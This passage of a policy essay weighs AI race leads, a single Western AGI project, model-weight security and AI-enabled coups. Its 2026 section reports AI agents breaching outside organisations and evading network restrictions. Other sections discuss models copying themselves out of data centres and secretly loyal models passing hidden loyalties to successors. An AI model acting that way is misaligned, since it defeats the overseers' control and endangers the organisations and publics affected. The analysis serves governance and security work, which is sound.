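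Tests on simulated networks cannot settle whether AI could do that. They let evaluators repeat an attack many times and compare models. But an attacker cannot rehearse against the real target, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. And Winter-Levy points out that a copy of a secret network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it. If a model succeeded in nine out of ten simulated attacks, a president would still not know its chance of success against Russia.

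The agents would also have to follow the plan. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, published an incident report in August 2026 on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. An agent that strayed inside a rival's military network could expose the operation. Defenders will use AI too, and Chan and colleagues think cyberattacks and countermeasures could both advance at the speed of AI. Sulmeyer's argument is therefore good evidence that cyberattacks will become more dangerous, but it does not establish that one side could win a war with them.

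### What a six-month lead would be worth

The table compares the advantage of a six-month lead at the late-2026 pace of AI progress and at ten times that pace. A six-month lead means that a rival on the same path will have the leader's present system in six months. The table does not show whether a tenfold speed-up will happen.

| | Today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress between leader and rival, measured at today's pace | 6 months | 5 years |
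| Wait until a rival on the same path catches up with the leader's present system | 6 months | 6 months |
| Wait if the rival's own research stays at today's pace | 6 months | 5 years |
| Share of a three-year building programme that the leader finishes in six months | One-sixth | One-sixth |

At today's pace, the length of the tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, doubles about every 3.6 months, so a model six months ahead can complete tasks about three times as long. If the leader's model can do a task that takes a person a working week, the rival's can do one that takes about a day and a half. This advantage would be useful to an army, but it is too small for anyone to start a nuclear war over it.

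If AI made software research ten times faster, a six-month lead would put the leader's software five years ahead, but its ships, satellites and interceptors would be only six months ahead unless AI also sped up construction. The lead would help most with code-breaking, hacking and analysing data the leader already had. It could last much longer if the rival lacked the chips to speed up its own research, and a lead that lasted five years would also give the leader time to finish its building programme.

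Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would see a new network of ocean sensors and have time to respond, but they might never notice that an enemy had become much better at reading satellite images. If AI progress accelerated very quickly, a state's weapons could therefore be vulnerable for a short time without the state knowing. The leader might not be sure of its advantage either. The Modern War Institute expects such leads to be brief and hard to assess at the time.

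A president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would have to decide whether to believe it. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads, with no way to test the plan first. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Some strategists, however, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and might consider an imperfect strike worth threatening. Even with better AI, how much damage is acceptable would remain a political judgement.

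Superintelligence might also give a state non-nuclear ways to coerce others, such as economic pressure. The record so far suggests this is difficult. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but still cannot make it comply on the matters it cares about most. But fear of a decisive lead could do harm long before any state had one. A government that doubts its deterrent may build more warheads or let lower-ranking officers launch them without orders from the capital, which raises the risk of accidental war even if the leading state could never have carried out a disarming strike.

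## Would one project be safer and more secure than several companies?

A government has reason to stop spies from stealing its country's best AI models and to keep them under control, even if it never expects to disarm a rival. Aschenbrenner thinks a single project would do both better than competing companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that claim in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note. Their best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but they are most confident that nobody should be sure it would be good.

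### What a merger would change

A single Western project could test a model without the risk that a Western rival would overtake it. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect a smaller gain than it might seem, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also help safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, since few customers can judge how a model behaves inside the company that built it.

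A merger's effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips could speed up American work and lengthen the United States' lead, giving it more time to be cautious. But bureaucracy might slow the merged project, and China might merge its own companies in response. A president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause.

A merger could also help or harm security. The project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with, and the government would protect it closely. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to watch than the separate companies would have had combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect better defences to keep out criminals and weaker states, so dangerous models would spread to fewer people.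 They are less sure about China, which has the skill and money for a serious attempt to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing in the project, and the project would be closely tied to the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than they would get from competing companies. Its founders could require it to let many firms adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But without rivals, the project would not need to sell its models to survive, so it would sell them only because of the rules. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing account of what would make the project keep to such rules once it was very powerful. This is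 their main reason for opposing centralisation.

Their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They think there is a less than 10% chance that AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend will cause a catastrophe, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could agree with most of their analysis and still want a merger, if merging would reduce that danger even modestly. They also say they could be wrong about security or about whether Congress would manage to regulate separate companies.

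Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger is coming anyway, though Aschenbrenner might reply that it is. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earned three times what it cost to train, two companies could each build it, split the revenue equally and still make a profit. A software-driven intelligence explosion could put one company far ahead of the rest, so Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. That would limit the leader's power, but spies could then try to steal those weights from the buyers as well as from the leader.

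Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of an arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one design, a central project would train and test basic models and leave companies to adapt and sell them. In another, separate companies would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Aschenbrenner's main argument for a merger is that it would give the government the power to slow everyone down. The second design would give it that power without creating a monopoly.

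### What spies would want

Developers have to protect both their model weights and their research secrets. RAND (2024) considers weights easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can remember. Weights take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most employees can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and the government, and sorted defences into five security levels by the attacker they should stop. RAND's study identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and Level 5 is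 for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

A task force has drafted requirements for Level 5 security, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer following the standard would train its best models, and use them internally, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in enclaves within that network, each in a single building, where chips run only approved code. Staff would work in rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and two people would have to approve sensitive operations.

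A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if other defences failed. If the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries one megabit a second, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about six months to copy them. The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether developers can solve this problem.

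Such a limit does little to protect research secrets, since a few lines of code would pass through the same connection in well under a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 ways to steal these secrets, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It recommends dividing the secrets so that few people know a complete method. At the top two of its own five levels, a developer might also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who cannot discuss their work freely will probably make slower progress, which would reduce the lead these restrictions are meant to protect.

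Few of these measures require a merger, though some may require government help. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers can vet staff thoroughly enough, and say companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude from interviews with more than 20 specialists that hostile states are too strong for any company to resist alone. They want the government to share classified warnings, help with vetting and pay for protection that a company could not justify commercially. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies. But Aschenbrenner, who has no such interest, also thinks the companies need the government's help.

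The task force hopes to make Level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The date is that late partly because chipmakers need years to add the necessary features. A merged project would face the same delay as separate companies, because it would need the same chips and buildings. It could concentrate scarce security staff in one place, but it would also have to move researchers and equipment there while attackers were watching.

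### One target or several

Suppose three companies hold equally good models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to spies in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 27%, so a single project with a 20% chance would be safer. But if all three companies use the same flawed software, so that an attack that works on one works on all, that chance falls towards 10%, and the single project looks worse.

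The companies' models are also unlikely to be equally good. If the company with the weakest security is also a year behind, a thief gains less by stealing its model. A government could therefore concentrate its security help on whichever companies are at the frontier.

A theft from a merged project could also do more damage. Separate companies already divide research secrets in roughly the way Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, so a spy at OpenAI learns little about unpublished work at Google. A merger would bring those secrets together. The project could limit what its teams share with each other, but stricter limits would reduce the benefit of combining the researchers.

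### Companies' and governments' records

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device allegedly hidden at the company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that cameras recorded the engineer, a Saudi citizen, near the room on several dates, and that he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used the room to brief government officials.

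Officials presented the Saudi engineer's arrest as a matter of national security. Prosecutors later said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But he is charged with intercepting conversations, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. A week later they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and he has pleaded not guilty. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that his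 lawyer looks forward to defending the case. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay.

The case is therefore poor evidence that foreign spies have penetrated OpenAI. If the allegations are true, it shows how easily an employee could record conversations that securing the model weights would not protect. A classified facility would have banned recorders. But OpenAI found the device about two days after somebody installed it, and CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the company said it had no sign that the accused employee had taken weights, source code or customer data.

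The Department of Justice charged a Google software engineer with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets related to AI. In a separate case, it accused engineers of transferring hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging service. RAND also counts at least one irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time.

Governments have lost important secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security officers had cleared, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while he worked on the Manhattan Project. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden took a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency. Two years later, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. Most of the records came from background checks, and a secret AI project would have to compile the same kind of file on its staff.

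The closest precedent for stolen weights is probably a set of hacking tools, widely attributed to the National Security Agency, that an anonymous group published in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The tools were software, so the agency could not get them back once they were public.

Counting such cases cannot settle whether governments or companies are better at security, because governments have kept more secrets for longer and against more determined enemies, and the most successful thefts from either may still be unknown. Aschenbrenner is probably right that strict vetting and isolated networks would stop many attackers who could steal from a company today. But Fuchs and Snowden were both authorized insiders, and a merged project would need to authorize thousands of people.

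### What the companies did in 2026

Developers also have to guard against the models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of a data centre as a kind of disloyal insider, and expect most defences against spies to help against it too. Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies will not slow down when they discover such a danger, a claim that events in 2026 partly tested.

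OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed another incident in September, and later that month an OpenAI agent evaded network restrictions during training. In each case, a company lost control of agents it was supposed to be testing or training safely.

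Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

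A defender of private development can say that this is what responsible companies should do. The pauses happened even though competitors were close behind, no law required them, and a public release was at stake. Aschenbrenner's claim that companies cannot slow down was therefore too strong.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that the companies paused only after agents had reached outside systems, and that the first pauses were short, whereas his own example was a delay of three months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run, and Anthropic released new models in September too. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. In February Anthropic had also done almost exactly what Aschenbrenner predicted, by dropping a pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and saying it would not pause without a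 significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

A national project could have stopped all American frontier work at once, but only if its leaders chose to, and in September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A law that let officials order a pause would also depend on their willingness to use it. But with separate companies, one that was worried could still have paused its own work without the president's agreement.

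### Safety features that do not need a merger

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should merge the companies. The last column of the table, which is not part of her proposal, lists what separate companies would need in order to adopt each feature.

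| Feature | What it involves | What separate companies would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports of dangerous abilities, an emergency channel and a way for staff to dissent | Their own decision, plus legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Agreed danger thresholds, and emergency pauses that staff or leaders can start | Their own decision, or a law that binds every company |
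| Board oversight | Technical experts who can refuse a new training run | An act of Congress, if the board is to have legal authority |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks but does not manage them | Their own decision |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking of foreign projects and plans for theft or military threats | Government intelligence and diplomacy |
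| Verification project | Technology to check compliance with an international agreement | Help from chipmakers, and governments willing to negotiate |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do without people | Their own decision |

Companies already do some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse bases her reporting rules partly on their safety frameworks, which set how much a model's effective compute may grow before the company must test it again. In 2025 the threshold was a doubling at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. If effective compute rose a hundredfold, OpenAI would have to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A regulator could set one threshold for all of them, which would stop a company from gaining an advantage by testing less often.

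The emergency channel is modelled on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies created in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A company could use a similar system to warn its executives and the government. The warning would be useful only if someone had the authority to act on it, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board the power to refuse a training run.

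A government project could adopt the whole list at once, while separate companies might adopt only the convenient parts. But Congress would have to pass the law creating the board in either case. If Congress could bind a secret project that the president considered vital to national security, it could presumably also bind three or four companies.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The following month, METR published an independent investigation of what the agents had done. If a classified project's agents had broken into a private company, officials might have treated the cause as a state secret. The victim might never have learned who attacked it, and other developers would have had less chance to prevent the same failure.

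Private companies are secretive too, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's later assessment show. Strong security increases secrecy under either form of ownership, because rules that stop researchers from telling a spy about a new method also make it harder for them to warn an outside expert about a dangerous one. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a model's failures could help someone exploit them.

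Hadshar and Davidson's point about competitors matters most here, because an employee who leaves one company can explain a safety problem to another, even if a contract limits what he may reveal. In a single classified project, he would have no comparable employer to go to and could face prosecution for describing the problem in public. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and a representative for dissenting staff who would keep their names secret. But under this proposal, reports would go mainly to the project's own board, auditors and political leaders, who might be the people the employee was worried about.

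Security-cleared inspectors could examine secret work without publishing it, whether at a company or in a state project. They would need a right to report to Congress that neither the president nor the project's managers could revoke, because otherwise the people under inspection would decide who heard the results.

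## Who would hold power over the project?

Inspectors who report to Congress can restrain the leaders of an AI project only while those leaders depend on other people. Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that superintelligence would reduce that dependence. He raises the point against chief executives, while Katzke and Futerman use it to argue that a country could lose its democracy even if it won a race to build superintelligence. According to Chan and colleagues, the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. Taking over a government from inside also requires a smaller advantage than defeating a nuclear power, because the people best placed to try it already hold part of the government's power.

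### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions that could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that could replace those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle to a coup.

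The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an army that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first if the two conflict. AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the armed forces would eventually buy one. A few people might also keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan political campaigns, break into military networks or design weapons.

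How serious each danger is depends on who is in charge.

| Danger | Chief executive | Head of government | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Can make the company's models obey management, but commands no troops | Can claim legal authority over officials and soldiers, and so over the AI that replaces them | Can argue that combat requires strict obedience, and controls the weapons |
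| Hidden loyalty | Best placed to arrange it, because the company trains the models | Would need help inside a company or a state project | Would need the same help, and might unknowingly buy AI that is loyal to someone else |
| Exclusive access | Can demand unrestricted models for the sake of productivity | Can demand them for national security, and use them to win elections or pursue opponents | A few officers cleared to use the best hacking tools could turn them on the rest of the armed forces |

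A state project would combine some of these positions. Its director could shape the models as a chief executive does, and would have the army as a customer from the start. In a scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* set in 2030, the head of an American government project makes its military AI secretly loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with robots. Nobody outside the project detects the loyalty in time, because the project is far ahead of everyone who might check its work.

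Hidden loyalty is the most speculative of these dangers. Researchers have built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could put it into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Doing so unnoticed will become easier as AI takes over the research. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026, so an executive there would still have had to get such a change past many people.

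A government could also demand loyalty openly, by specifying it when it buys an AI system. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in a lecture published by LawAI that AI could greatly expand presidential power within current constitutional doctrine. He thinks this requires neither AGI nor superintelligence.

### Old checks and the people who enforce them

Aschenbrenner trusts the state because it has controlled dangerous power before. In *Situational Awareness* he calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who valued institutions that had proved themselves over time. He argues that the US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but such institutions restrain it, and nobody proposes to balance its power with private nuclear arsenals.

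Company boards have no comparable record. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, observes that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for that purpose. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why the state's good record may not last. They disagree about how much AI the government should use, though none of them wants to keep it out altogether. They worry that the existing checks rely on people to carry out the president's orders. An official who refuses an unlawful order has some legal protection, and one who obeys it may be prosecuted under a later president. AI trained to obey would have neither reason to hesitate. It would also be designed to keep secrets, so it would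 not warn the press or Congress. It might finish an unlawful action before a court could stop it, or act online without revealing that it worked for the government.

An unlawful order is more likely to stay secret when fewer people are needed to carry it out. If an order needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%. Real officials influence one another, and a leader would choose the ten carefully, so the exact figures mean little.

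The historical record supports O'Keefe and colleagues more on exposing wrongdoing than on refusing orders. They cite the massacre at My Lai and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which became public scandals because somebody spoke up after American soldiers had already committed the crimes. Refusal can do some good even when it fails to stop an order. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and a third official carried out the order. The resignations caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. An obedient AI system would have dismissed the prosecutor, and there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

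Some checks do not depend on subordinates refusing orders. Congress can withhold money, judges can rule against the government, and voters can remove a president, though these checks still rely on officials to obey the judges and count the votes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a government that could live on taxes from AI companies would, like some oil-rich governments, depend less on its citizens' prosperity.

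If a project automated its researchers in 2028, the country would still rely on human soldiers, since no army yet has robots that can replace them. A director who tried to seize the government then would probably fail. Existing checks on power would weaken later, as the government automated its own work. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger for putting the state in charge during an emergency than for leaving it in charge afterwards.

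The checks may also be weaker now than he supposed in 2024. O'Keefe and colleagues' Lawfare article lists recent strains on them, including mass firings of inspectors general, politicisation of the military's legal corps, and attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse. The list leaves out evidence that some checks still work. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government about three weeks after the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. But if AI research were moving ten times as fast, three weeks would bring roughly seven months of progress at today's pace.

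Forethought's note points out that a private company faces one check that a state project lacks. Its government starts with far greater force and can monitor the company or take it over if it becomes too powerful. Nobody in the country could do the same to a government-run project. The note still favors a government-led project, partly on the grounds that the state will probably intervene anyway and a hasty takeover would be worse. It states that this preference is based only on the scenario in which the first AGI project becomes a world government.

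The state's power over companies can also be dangerous. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a firm may become easier to seize as it automates, because its employees are no longer essential. A president who took over an AI company in 2024 would have needed its researchers to stay, but one who took over a fully automated company might need only the data centres, the weights and the passwords.

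### One ring or several

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which offers control over the world and corrupts those who use it. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be the best option, but wants anyone who chooses it to understand its flaws.

He thinks it is wrong to gather enough power to take over the world, whatever the purpose, because everyone else would then live at the mercy of whoever held it. He compares them to slaves with a kind master. He does not object to people gaining influence by persuading others or selling them something useful.

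He argues that power corrupts by insulating people from social pressure. Most people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them if they don't. The leader of a dominant project would face little of this pressure, and subordinates would hide bad news from him. The post would also attract people who wanted power. Even a well-meaning leader would have a reason to keep control, because giving it away would limit what he could do later.

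Cotton-Barratt thinks three projects would be considerably safer than one. They would have to compete for customers, and selling good AI cheaply would make everyone else stronger. Customers could demand evidence that the models had no hidden loyalty to their makers. If one project behaved badly, the other two could help punish it. He admits that the three might collude. An intelligence explosion could also put one of them so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it.

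A defender of a state project can reply that private companies do not answer to voters. They compete for paying customers, so a poor country or an unemployed worker has little influence over them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier, but he wants a well-funded research commons rather than a state monopoly. Aschenbrenner goes further and calls it a great achievement of civilisation that governments have the biggest guns, because people can then settle their disputes in court.

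Elections are an advantage of state control, but a secret project would hide much of what voters need to know, and American voters do not represent the rest of the world. Forethought would therefore give several democracies fixed shares of the votes in a joint project, under an agreement they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, but to do so effectively they would need something it could not easily take from them, such as their own copy of the weights or control over part of the chip supply.

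Having several companies build frontier AI under an elected government would partly address both complaints. The companies could check one another, the government could overrule any of them, and voters could replace the government. This arrangement would fail if the government gained control of all the companies or if one company became too powerful to regulate.

### What the safeguards would stop

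Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. Safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone are therefore the most useful. A removable safeguard may still help, because some leaders would not plan a coup from the start but would take power if it were easy.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. This would make it harder for a president to put a loyal friend in charge without scrutiny. Senators would also know that the project existed. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But confirmation would not restrain an official whose ambitions grew later, or a president who gave the orders himself.

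Congress and the courts could supervise the project after that, if they had enough information and could act fast enough. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically update congressional committees, answer subpoenas and obey court orders. Such a system would stop an agency from quietly ignoring a judge. They pose these as research questions and do not claim that anyone knows how to build such a system. The executive might retrain the system to remove these features. Congress could respond by funding only approved models and having independent bodies keep a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, a technique that *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends. A changed fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty built in before approval.

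AI that refused unlawful orders would be the closest substitute for a soldier's conscience. It should block a plainly illegal order, such as one to arrest the legislature, but a president's lawyers could make other orders look legal, so somebody would have to decide how the AI should interpret the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar find a problem with every method they consider. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers would have too much power. If it always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading, it might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. They recommend testing models and their rules on as many strange cases as possible.

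They also suggest, more tentatively, a narrower rule under which autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. This seems more promising than a general duty to obey the law, because it lets humans refuse orders where refusal matters most. It would also largely avoid the Pentagon's objection that AI might refuse an order in the middle of a foreign operation. However, it would not stop a leader from using AI to watch his opponents or prosecute them selectively.

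Developers could publish the rules that their models are trained to follow, known as model specifications. Anyone could then see whether a government model's rules put the president above the law or favored his party. For military systems, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose publishing a redacted version and showing the full one to several trusted bodies. Publication would discourage open loyalty to a president or party, but a model with a hidden loyalty might follow the published rules until a critical moment. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it.

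Congress, the courts and opposition parties could also have access to the same models as the president, so that he would not have the only superhuman legal or political adviser. Sharing is also dangerous, as 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* notes, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends a different approach for each ability. Most people could use strategic advice safely. Hacking tools should go first to those who protect critical systems, and several government bodies should supervise weapons research without spreading the results. Equal access would also require a fair share of the chips, because a committee that could run a hundred copies of a model could not compete with a White House that could run a million.

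Keeping several projects under one security standard would make it harder for a single hidden loyalty to spread through the whole government. Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. With separate projects, each developer would have rivals skilled enough to examine its models, and the armed forces could buy from more than one. The armed forces would have to check that their suppliers were independent, since three drone makers that used the same company's AI to design their software could share a hidden flaw.

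Dividing AI development among separate companies would not limit the power of a president who could make all of them obey. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already shown that officials can penalize a company for refusing their terms. Officials could also use a common security standard to pressure companies if they could deny approval to any that refused their demands. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the approval criteria into law and letting companies appeal to a court before they lost approval.
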